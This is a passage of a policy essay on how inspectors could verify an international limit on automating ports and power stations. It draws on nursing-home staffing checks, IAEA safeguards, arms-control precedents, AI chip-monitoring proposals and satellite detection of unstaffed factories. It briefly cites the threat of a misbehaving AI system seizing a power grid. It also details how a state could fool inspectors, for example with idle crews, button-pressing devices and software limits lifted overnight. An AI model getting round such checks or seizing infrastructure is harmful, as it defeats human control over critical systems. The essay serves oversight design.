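American nursing homes are the closest parallel to a control room, because the violation is often a shift with too few people. Inspectors arrive unannounced, but only about once a year. Until recently the homes reported their own staffing, for a short period around the inspection. Researchers who obtained daily payroll records for the whole year found lower staffing than the homes had reported. *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (VUMC News, 2019) reported that staffing rose around the inspection and returned to normal after the inspectors left.

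Huang and Hirth, who also studied daily staffing, note that an inspection reveals true quality only if its timing is random or if quality doesn't change from day to day. Because staffing can change overnight, inspections of it need to be randomly timed.

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) followed homes through the whole inspection cycle. Homes put in less effort after an inspection, when another was unlikely for months, and more as the next one came due. Patients' survival rose and fell with that effort, so the extra effort was probably real care and not just tidier paperwork. The paper also models how homes respond to different schedules. It estimates that making the timing unpredictable would produce as much additional effort as 10% more inspections, and that inspectors would learn almost as much about quality. That estimate depends on the model, but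 the drop in effort after inspections comes directly from the records.

A gain of 10% is useful but smaller than the theory might suggest, and random timing leaves some homes uninspected for long periods. If every home had a one-in-twelve chance of inspection each month, about one in eight would go two years without one. A regulator can prevent this by setting a maximum gap between visits. An owner who knows the maximum is close will prepare, which makes that visit less informative but does the patients no harm. Regulators should avoid a minimum gap, including the unwritten one that arises when inspectors habitually don't return to a place they have just seen, because the owner then knows when it is safe to send staff home.

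## Nuclear safeguards as a model for limits on automation

A national regulator can inspect a facility on random days and fine the owner for having too few staff. If several states agreed to keep people in control of their ports and power stations, nobody would have that authority over all of them. Each state would want proof that the others were keeping the agreement but would not want foreigners studying its own power grid.

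The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on a similar problem for decades. Under a system called safeguards, its inspectors check that states use nuclear material only as they have promised. By its own count, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

Most of these states must declare all their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Accounting, seals and cameras mainly test correctness. The IAEA also looks for undeclared sites, and an agreement called the Additional Protocol gives it wider powers to do so.

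### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA plans its inspections around three numbers. One is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it counts only uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and sets the quantity at 25 kg if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kg if it is less enriched. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

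Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to IAEA data reported by Azatutyun, Radio Free Europe's Armenian service. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) similarly write in *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 weapons.

Safeguards also set a timeliness goal for how quickly inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. This goal is roughly based on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

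| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and an IAEA (2025) report on Iran still used the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. For metal, the goal is three or four times longer than a state would need to make the parts, so the state could finish them before inspectors were due to notice.

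The third number is the detection probability, and the glossary's usual targets for it are 90%, 50% and 20%. Under the formula for the inspection game, a 20% chance of detection deters a state that would lose at least four times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating. A state that depends on trade may meet that condition, but one that thinks it needs a bomb to survive probably does not.

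Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A state could divert a significant quantity, 8 kg, by emptying four cans and perhaps refilling them with something of the same weight. Inspectors who measure cans at random need to check 44 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, 16 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. The state could instead take 80 grams from every can. Inspectors could then detect the diversion by measuring any one can, but only with an instrument that can detect a 4% loss.

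### A material balance

Inspectors can count cans, but they have to measure powders and liquids, some of which stay behind in pipes and filters. The owner adds up what should be there and compares it with what its staff measure. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = starting stock + increases − decreases − final stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 395 kg. It should have 105 kg left. Staff measure 102 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for.

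This doesn't mean that anyone took it. The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of about 0.5% for such a plant, or 2 kg for the 400 kg processed. If inspectors accept a 1% risk of a false alarm, they react only when more than about 4.7 kg appears to be missing. If somebody had taken 8 kg, inspectors would have had about a 95% chance of detecting it.

At a plant ten times as large, the uncertainty is 20 kg and the alarm threshold is about 47 kg. The chance of detecting the same 8 kg loss falls below 3%. Drawing up the balance every month would reveal a sudden theft, but a state that took less than a kilogram each month could still hide the loss in the measurement error. Large plants therefore also need other checks.

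Fuel assemblies are much easier to account for because they are separate, numbered objects. Their balance should be exactly zero, and any difference means that somebody has made a mistake or moved an assembly.

### What inspectors do between balances

Before a new plant receives nuclear material, the state has to give the IAEA the plant's design, and inspectors check that the building matches it. They can return to check again until they have confirmed that the owner has decommissioned the plant. They also keep a list of the equipment essential to its operation.

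Inspectors use seals to find out whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. The simpler type is a numbered, single-use seal on a loop of wire. An electronic seal monitors its loop continuously and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors have to examine the container and the loop as well as the seal, since someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact.

Cameras and radiation detectors record what happens while inspectors are away. If the state agrees, they also transmit data to the IAEA, including reports on whether the equipment is working. These reports would make it harder to pass off a deliberate shutdown of the equipment as a fault, as some operators of American pollution monitors may have done.

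When the IAEA finds a broken seal or a gap in a recording, it measures the material again rather than treating the finding as proof of theft. If all the material is there, the question is settled.

Inspectors may arrive unannounced or at short notice. At some fuel factories, the owner submits operating data to an electronic mailbox before learning when inspectors will come, so it can't adjust the data to fit the visit. Inspectors may also visit several plants at the same time so that a state can't move material between plants to have it counted twice.

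### Inspecting a port or a power station

Suppose a group of states agrees that at certain ports and power stations, no crane, circuit breaker or turbine valve may move until a person on site operates a manual control. Emergency shutdowns are exempt. Each state declares its sites, the machines at each site, each machine's manual control and the crew on each shift.

| Safeguards technique | What it would check | How a state could get around it |
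|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Crew lists against entries at the gate; manual commands against machine movements | Pay people to sit idle; build a device that operates the control |
| Design verification | That no other path leads to the machine | Add one after the visit |
| Seals | The cabinets where the manual controls are wired in | Use an undeclared path elsewhere |
| Cameras and remote data | Whether a person is at the control | Have him press the button whenever a light comes on |
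| Unannounced inspection | Whether the crew can work with the automation disconnected | Keep a skilled crew that normally does nothing |

The crew is the easiest thing to count. If 31 people are inside at midnight, 44 enter and 40 leave, 35 should be inside in the morning. The owner could send its crew list to a mailbox before every shift, and inspectors could compare it with the gate records and sometimes with a head count. They would have to visit neighbouring sites at the same time, in case the owner moved one crew between them.

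Inspectors could check for automation by comparing the number of people on site with the amount of work done. If a crane driver can move about 30 containers an hour, a terminal that moves 300 an hour needs at least ten drivers at the controls. If only six people have come through the gate, software must be moving some of the containers. Inspectors could estimate the terminal's output from ships' cargo papers and time in port, which they can get without entering the site. However, finding ten people on site wouldn't prove that they are driving the cranes.

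Sealed counters could provide stronger evidence. The manual control would be wired in series with the machine, like the key in the chlorine pump example, so that every start required a separate manual command. One counter would record the commands and another the starts, and the totals should match, as with fuel assemblies. If a breaker closed 412 times in a month and its control was used 409 times, the owner would have to explain the other three closings. A small motor fixed to the control could issue the commands without a person and the totals would still match, so the inspectors would also need a camera there.

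The seals would go on the cabinets that hold this wiring, not on the control itself, because the operator has to be able to use it. At a new site, design verification before start-up would use the same audit as for the pump. The audit is easier at that stage because cables are still exposed and nobody has to stop production.

For the unannounced test, inspectors would arrive during an ordinary shift, have the automation disconnected and watch the crew run the machines by hand for a few hours. At a port, this might mean one crane and a short delay. At a power station, a mistake could cut off customers' power, so the state would probably insist on testing one generator at low output. An owner could pass the test with a skilled crew that does nothing on other days. The test therefore suits an agreement that requires states to be able to run their infrastructure by hand, but it would provide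 little evidence of whether they are obeying a ban on automation.

### Counting missiles at the gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for counting at a gate. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah.

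The Votkinsk factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar from the outside. To tell them apart, inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, used X-ray equipment to look inside canisters, and could have a limited number of canisters opened each year. They could do this without entering the factory, so the Soviets could keep their production methods secret.

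Gate monitoring worked for missiles because a missile is too big to leave a fenced site unnoticed, and because the inspectors knew what a banned one looked like. Inspectors at a port's gate could easily count the people going in, but they couldn't see what those people do inside, which is what matters. The software that might replace them comes and goes through a network cable. Gate monitoring can therefore show that a port has too few people to do the work by hand, but little else.

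### Where the comparison fails

A state can make, move or hide plutonium but can't copy it. If 8 kg leaves a store, the store has 8 kg less, and the material has to be somewhere. People are harder to account for, because a person leaving a crew isn't in itself evidence of a violation, and a state can train a replacement in months. Software is harder still, because copying it leaves the original in place.

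This also makes it hard to define a significant quantity of automation. One possible definition comes from the power grid, where operators in continental Europe hold reserves to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of three large reactors. An agreement could define one significant quantity as 3,000 MW that software can switch off without a person. A state with 100 power stations of 500 MW each would have to violate the rule at six of them to reach that quantity, and inspectors would need to check 32 stations for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the six.

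That calculation assumes that the six stations are still in violation when the inspectors arrive. If the limit exists only in software, a state can keep all 100 stations in compliance during inspections and later remove the limit from every one in a single night, a change that the earlier inspections could not detect.

Inspectors checking limits on automation also couldn't settle doubts about a broken seal as easily as the IAEA can. If a seal on a plutonium store breaks, the IAEA can measure the plutonium to find out whether anyone took any. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a control cabinet can check that the wiring is correct today, but they can't tell whether software ran the machine last week unless the counters and cameras kept working.

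Secrecy is another problem, though safeguards already accommodate some trade secrets. At certain uranium enrichment plants, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but under rules that protect the technology. A state may also request a special accounting area around a sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without seeing the step.

Power stations would be harder to protect. To confirm that no path bypasses the operator, inspectors need a list of every path to every important machine, which a saboteur would also want. The state could let inspectors read the diagrams in a locked room and leave with only a yes or a no for each machine, but other states would then have to trust inspectors who couldn't show their evidence. Monitoring equipment is also a risk, because a camera or seal that transmits data abroad needs an outside connection. That connection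 would have to be separate from the control network or run through a one-way link.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to go from compliance to a violation that matters militarily or economically. Inspectors have to notice the violation early enough for other states to respond within that time. A state would need 7 to 10 days to make weapon parts from highly enriched uranium metal, and more time to assemble the weapon.

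For automation, breakout time depends mostly on whether the limit is in software or in the wiring. Suppose the 100 power stations each have 20 important controls. If software alone blocks automatic operation, one update could lift the block overnight. If every control is wired in series and an electrician needs two hours to bypass one, the work takes 4,000 hours. That is a full working week for 100 electricians, about as long as it takes to make the uranium parts.

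Inspectors could also detect the wiring work. An electronic seal that reports remotely would register the first opened cabinet on the first day, leaving most of the week for a response. The estimate is optimistic, because the state could prepare devices that press the buttons and install them all at once, although it would still have to install 2,000 of them in front of the cameras.

How short a breakout time is tolerable depends on why the states made the agreement. If they wanted to prevent anyone from gaining an economic advantage by automating first, a month of cheating would save some wages but shouldn't worry them much, so they could probably accept inspections every few months. If they wanted to make sure that a misbehaving AI system couldn't seize the power grid, even one unprotected night might be too long.

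Returning to compliance could take longer than breaking out, because a state that dismissed its crews would have to hire and train new ones before it could run the sites by hand again. Other states might therefore want notice of large layoffs at declared sites, even if the owner still had the minimum crew.

### Inspectors and money

IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at more than 1,300 sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That averages about 11 days per site, though the time differs greatly between a big fuel plant and a laboratory with a little uranium.

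The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, the Spanish edition of its budget, gives an operating regular budget of €436.1 million. Verification has recently taken a little under 40% of this budget. At 38%, it would get about €166 million a year, or roughly €127,000 per site and €12,000 per day in the field, though much of this pays for laboratories, equipment and analysts at headquarters. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different years and leave out voluntary contributions.

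If the automation agreement covered 5,000 ports and power stations at the same cost per site, it would need about €640 million a year, nearly one and a half times the IAEA's operating budget. Checking control systems might also cost more per site than checking nuclear material, because inspectors would have to return after changes to the equipment. Sampling would reduce the cost, as would limiting the agreement to the largest sites.

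The IAEA would not have enough inspectors to monitor many sites permanently, as was done at Votkinsk. It has about 2,500 staff, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, but fewer than 300 are inspectors. With 30 inspectors at each site's gate, they could cover fewer than ten sites.

€640 million is small compared with what states spend on defence, and one large blackout could cost more. Getting states to pay is the greater difficulty. The EU noted in a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts that €124.2 million of regular contributions was still unpaid, nearly a third of what members owed for that year. The agency's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, called the operating environment more financially strained than ever, according to World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*. Inspectors of automation would presumably have the same unreliable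 income and a less established mission.

### Proposals for autonomous weapons and AI

The proposal closest to an automation limit concerns weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for a state to prove that a person had ordered an attack. The weapon system would record what the operator saw and the command they gave. The state would keep the record secret but send its hash to an international body. If another state later alleged that the weapon had chosen its own target, the accused state could release the record of that attack, and the body could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

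The idea would transfer well to ports and power stations, where a daily hash of the control log would work like the IAEA's mailbox and reveal nothing about the site. But a hash can't prove that the record was true when the state made it. Someone could log an invented operator in real time, much as Triton Logistics invented truck drivers. Gubrud and Altmann also accept a more basic limit, that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Their method can help investigate an incident, but can't show beforehand that a weapon has no autonomous mode.

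Work on AI agreements mostly avoids this difficulty by monitoring computer chips instead of software. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes rules for training large AI models. This training requires many specialised chips for a long time. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep records of the training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that the fingerprints matched the declared work. States would also track who owns the chips. The proposal covers only very large training runs on specialised chips, and Shavit notes that parts of it need further research.

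*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, extends this to the use of AI as well as its training, for systems that run on thousands of advanced chips. It borrows the distinction between correctness and completeness from the IAEA. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, another may still catch a violation. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, and that the system needs protection against abuse by those who run it.

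Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. This substitution is less attractive for ports and power stations, because foreigners with greater access also learn more about how to attack them.

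Chips have some of the properties that make plutonium verifiable. They are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The nuclear model therefore fits AI training much better than it fits automation. A program trained to run a crane may need only one ordinary computer at the port, so a state could obey every rule about large data centres and still automate all its cranes.

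### The sceptics' case

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI chips, calls the IAEA's system a "vital role model" and cites as successes the discovery of Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s and the discrepancies that inspectors found in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. A sceptic could cite the same cases as evidence against the model. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Iran accumulated a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA has lost track of it since the war of June 2025.

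According to Yamaguchi and Gambrell, Iran blocked inspectors from its enrichment sites after the war but let them visit others, such as the Bushehr power station. In June 2026 the IAEA's head said that inspections would resume under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, but the two governments contradicted each other about which sites would be open. The IAEA is the most experienced inspectorate in the world, and it lost track of enough material for ten weapons, so there is reason to doubt that a new inspectorate could keep track of software.

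The IAEA's safeguards failed in Iran because inspectors lost access, not because their methods were inadequate. Inspectors had known how much uranium Iran had, and when they could no longer check it, every government learned that they couldn't. The IAEA's safeguards glossary refers only to "credible assurances" of compliance, because absolute assurance isn't possible. A state that shut inspectors out of its ports would likewise alert other states, which could decide how to respond before they knew whether it had cheated.

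The sceptics' point about software is harder to answer. If governments rely on a check that misses most violations, it can be worse than no check, for example if they hold back on automation while a rival secretly automates more. Negotiators would have to decide whether the limit can be tied to wiring, people and other things that inspectors can examine. If it can't, states might do better with a narrower promise.

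Another weakness is that nuclear powers face less inspection than other states. In states without nuclear weapons, safeguards apply to all nuclear material. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. An agreement on automation would most need to bind the United States and China, since they lead in AI. They would have to accept far more intrusive inspection of their power stations than they have ever accepted of their nuclear plants.

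## Finding automated facilities that nobody declared

Even if the United States and China let inspectors into every power station they declared, either could leave some automated sites off its list. Inspecting the listed sites can't show that the list is complete. If a state declares 100 sites and runs 110, inspectors could visit all 100, find no violations and still learn nothing about the other ten.

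Some sites, such as container ports, are too big to hide, so an inspector with a map can check that they have all been declared. Factories, warehouses and pumping stations are harder to check because there are thousands of them and they look alike. A state could also admit that a building exists but claim that the agreement doesn't cover it, for example because it is idle.

### The buildings next door in Iraq

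Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had declared three nuclear facilities at its Al Tuwaitha research centre, two reactors and a fuel laboratory, and the IAEA inspected them. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had used other buildings across the site for a secret weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes work there on separating plutonium and enriching uranium. Inspectors had missed it because their routine access covered only agreed points inside the declared facilities.

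Iraq also had larger undeclared plants elsewhere, some of which it didn't yet have to report. A state had to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could almost finish building one without telling anybody. The IAEA closed this gap in 1992.

At least one other government already suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya, and in the year before the war several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases for its centrifuges. They gave the IAEA none of this evidence, perhaps because it didn't show where in Iraq the equipment was going. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about Al Tarmiya anyway, since it would have needed much stronger evidence to demand access to an undeclared site.

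### North Korea refuses

The IAEA could make such a demand, known as a special inspection, and it tried to do so in 1993. In 1992, North Korea had declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths, and laboratories analysed the particles the cloths picked up. The results indicated several batches, so the country probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

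The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures nearby. They looked like radioactive waste stores that North Korea had tried to disguise, and samples of the waste would have helped show how much plutonium the plant had produced. North Korea said these were military sites and refused access. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, requested a special inspection. North Korea rejected that too and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported it to the Security Council, which couldn't force North Korea to accept the inspection either.

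The agency had detected a false declaration using ordinary inspections and one outside tip, a better result than in Iraq. But the location helped, because the suspect buildings stood beside a plant that inspectors were already visiting.

Undeclared facilities are much easier to find when the host country wants to be believed, as South Africa's case shows. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. The inspectors asked about a shaft in the Kalahari Desert that had been built for nuclear tests and hidden under a concrete pad used for car maintenance. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

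### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997, and each state can choose whether to accept it. *States’ Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) lists what a state that accepts it must declare. The state must describe the use and contents of each building near a declared facility, which deals with Iraq's trick at Al Tuwaitha. It must also report its uranium mines, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and its plans for the next ten years.

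Inspectors can ask for access to any location, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum falls to two hours for another building on a site where they are already inspecting or checking the design. They can take environmental samples both inside and outside declared facilities, using the kind of swipes that exposed North Korea.

Even with these powers, the IAEA is slow to reach conclusions. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the declared material and was still evaluating whether any undeclared material existed.

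An agreement on automation could copy the wider declarations used in nuclear safeguards almost unchanged. States could describe every building on a declared site, report purchases of remote-control equipment and disclose plans to cut crews. Short-notice inspections would help less than they do in nuclear safeguards. Uranium particles stay on the walls after the equipment has gone, so a state with a day's warning can rarely hide that it enriched uranium in a building. But a day is enough time to bring a crew into an automated facility and switch off the software.

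Environmental sampling has no real equivalent either, because software leaves no physical residue. Inspectors would have to look for weaker traces. A manual control that operators have supposedly pressed 400 times a month for three years should look worn, and a telephone company may have records of commands arriving from outside. An owner can replace a worn button or wear out a new one, so this would be supporting evidence at best.

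### Iran in late 2026

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. The interim deal of June 2026 has still not brought inspectors back to Iran's bombed enrichment plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report of November 19, 2026, carried by the Jerusalem Post, says the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

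On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the breach predated the bombing and concerned the completeness of Iran's declarations. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had never explained them. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and each can veto any measure.

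Inspectors may also be unable to find a plant that has been declared. Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment facility at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Without a location to visit, inspectors can verify little more than if Iran had never declared the plant.

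IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council on October 28 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Without inspectors on the ground, his assessment must rest mostly on satellite images, which can't rule out work in tunnels. In its November report, quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing, though this isn't evidence of diversion.

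Iran says it won't admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war has definitively ended and its other conditions are met. It also argues that whatever inspectors learn will reach the United States, which could use it to choose targets. Iran benefits from saying this, but the worry is reasonable, because a report on which equipment survived an attack would help anyone planning another. Inspections of a power grid would raise the same worry, and a state would probably shut inspectors out just when its rivals most wanted to know what it was doing.

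### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a different tool for undeclared sites, the challenge inspection. Any member state can have international inspectors sent to any place in another member state. The accusing state submits its request to the director-general of the organisation that runs the inspections and to that organisation's 41-member Executive Council.

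Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can't refuse an inspection. The Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing state may ask to send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal.

The host has other ways to protect its secrets. It can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land in the country before letting them into the site. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors see only a limited number of rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way.

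These rules make sense for chemicals, which leave residues that are hard to remove in four and a half days. They would ruin an inspection meant to detect automation, because an owner could use the 108 hours to bring in a crew. The rules also let the owner log off the computers, which hold most of the evidence. Inspectors would need to see the control room within an hour or two, with the screens on. The host could shield almost anything else.

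No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and no later request seems to have become public. One reason is that members have gentler methods. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes informal clarifications, technical help and decisions that set specific targets for a state. These work better for a government that has fallen behind on its obligations than for one that is hiding a weapon.

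States probably also avoid requesting inspections because they fear the result. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state will call itself innocent, although it may only have cleaned up in time. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and can expect a request to inspect its own sites in return. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

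The power to request an inspection can deter cheating even if it is never used, and nobody knows how many governments have behaved better because of it. But a government deciding whether to cheat will notice that nobody asked for an inspection in more than two decades. In the inspection game, very rare inspections deter cheating only if the penalty is enormous.

### What an unstaffed plant looks like from outside

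Inspectors who are allowed to visit any site still need to know which ones to visit. Suppose a factory employs 300 people in three shifts of 100 and uses 5 megawatts of electricity. The owner replaces the operators with software. The motors and furnaces need as much power as before, and if the new computers use 50 kilowatts, the factory's electricity use rises by 1%. Nearly all of the factory's electricity ends up as heat, so its infrared image barely changes. The same lorries bring materials and take away products.

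When a plant is automated, the car park empties, buses stop running at shift changes, and the canteen stops ordering food. If each worker used 50 litres of water a shift, removing 300 worker-shifts a day would cut the plant's use by 15 cubic metres. An empty car park alone is weak evidence, since the plant may have closed, but normal freight and power use with hardly any commuters is suspicious.

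Many legitimate sites have empty car parks. Solar farms and many hydroelectric stations run with nobody on site, and some workers arrive by train or live next door. An inspector therefore has to compare a site with others in the same industry. A full car park doesn't prove that people are in control either, since the operators may be idle.

### What satellites can resolve

The sharpest commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel, so a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 15 by 6 pixels, and software can count it. Images with a resolution of 3 metres per pixel are available for most places almost daily, but the same car covers less than one pixel's area in them. Analysts could see that a car park is full but couldn't count the cars.

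Heat is much harder to locate. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of 100 metres, so a whole factory may cover only a few pixels. Most camera satellites also pass over in the late morning, when an owner could have a full day shift on site. They can't photograph a car park through cloud or in the dark, and an owner who automates only part of the day would automate the night first. Anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass, so the timing is as predictable as the EPA's one-day-in-six schedule.

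Research on AI agreements has concentrated on data centres. Scher and Thiergart judge that satellites can already help detect when data centres are being built and, using infrared, whether they are running, because constant computing and cooling may keep a building's temperature steady all day. They warn that images probably can't distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, although its cooling equipment might help identify it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives a more optimistic assessment of infrared for finding concealed data centres, and notes that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan its inspections.

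None of this gives an error rate for unstaffed factories. Analysts can find a data centre by the signs it produces, but they would have to identify an unstaffed factory by the absence of signs of workers. A steady temperature doesn't show that a factory is unstaffed, since a factory staffed in three shifts would have one too. To get an error rate, researchers would have to photograph several hundred factories whose shift rosters are known, have analysts guess which are unstaffed, and count the mistakes.

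The labour would be affordable. Looking at 10,000 sites once a month means 120,000 images a year. At ten minutes each, that is 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time analysts. Software could do much of the counting. Buying the images could cost more than paying the analysts, especially at the sharpest resolution.

| Signal | What automation does to it | How a host could mask it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and buses | Nearly disappear | Park old cars on the site; run empty buses |
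| Canteen deliveries, water and waste | Fall sharply | Keep ordering food; leave taps running |
| Electricity use | Hardly changes | No need |
| Heat | Hardly changes | No need |
| Freight | Stays the same, or rises if the plant starts running at night | Difficult, because ports, hauliers and customers have records too |

To hide an automated factory, a state has to fake the presence of people, which is much cheaper than concealing a centrifuge plant. A hundred old cars parked outside, at €1,000 each, would cost less than a few workers' wages for a year. Inspectors could notice that the cars never move, so the owner would need people to move them, but far fewer than a full crew.

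### 517 suspects and 18 violators

Because violations are rare, even a very good detection method can flag mostly honest sites. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial sites, 20 of them violate the agreement, and a satellite method catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It flags 18 of the 20 violators and 499 of the 9,980 honest sites, so only 3.5% of the 517 sites on the inspectors' list are violators.

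The mismatched door records posed the same problem on a smaller scale. The usual remedy is to add another signal, such as records of equipment sales. If this signal has the same error rates as the satellite and its errors are unrelated to the satellite's, it flags 16 of the 18 violators and only 25 of the 499 honest sites.

| Rule for inspecting a site | Sites to inspect | Violators among them | Violators missed |
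|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of 41 sites | 41 | Probably none | 20 |
| Satellite signal | 517 | 18 | 2 |
| Both signals | 41 | 16 | 4 |
| Either signal | 993 | 20 | Probably none |
| Three signals, all positive | 16 | 15 | 5 |

Requiring both signals shortens the list from 517 sites to 41, and 39% of the inspections find a violation. However, it misses four violators instead of two. The best rule, like the tolerable breakout time, depends on the purpose of the agreement. Missing four sites matters little if the aim is fair competition, but inspectors guarding against a misbehaving AI system should want the longer list.

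Combining signals shortens the list much less if the signals are not independent. Suppose half of the 499 honest suspects are sites that need few workers anyway, and that these sites always trigger the second signal too because they buy a lot of control equipment. The list then falls only to about 278 sites, of which 16 are violators.

Masking is a worse problem. If violators make their car parks look used and buy equipment through intermediaries, each signal might catch 30% of them instead of 90%. Requiring both signals would then flag about 25 honest sites and two violators. Analysts who had tested their method on factories with nothing to hide would see a list only about a third shorter than they expected, and would not know that it had become almost useless.

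The main obstacle to inspecting every site on the long list is political, not financial. At the IAEA's rough average of €12,000 for each day in the field, two days at each of 517 sites would cost about €12 million, and 41 sites would cost about €1 million. If every visit required a formal accusation, as a challenge inspection does, states would have to make 499 false accusations to catch 18 violators, and they haven't been willing to make even one. If the inspectorate could ask for access without accusing anyone, as it can under the Additional Protocol, a wrong guess would waste a day of the host's time.

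### Suppliers, workers and spies

The second signal could come from several sources. Iraq depended heavily on imported equipment, and the exporting countries didn't have to report those exports. The Additional Protocol now covers exports of equipment made especially for nuclear use. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, its lists leave out dual-use items, which also have ordinary uses, because member states wanted to limit the burden on industry.

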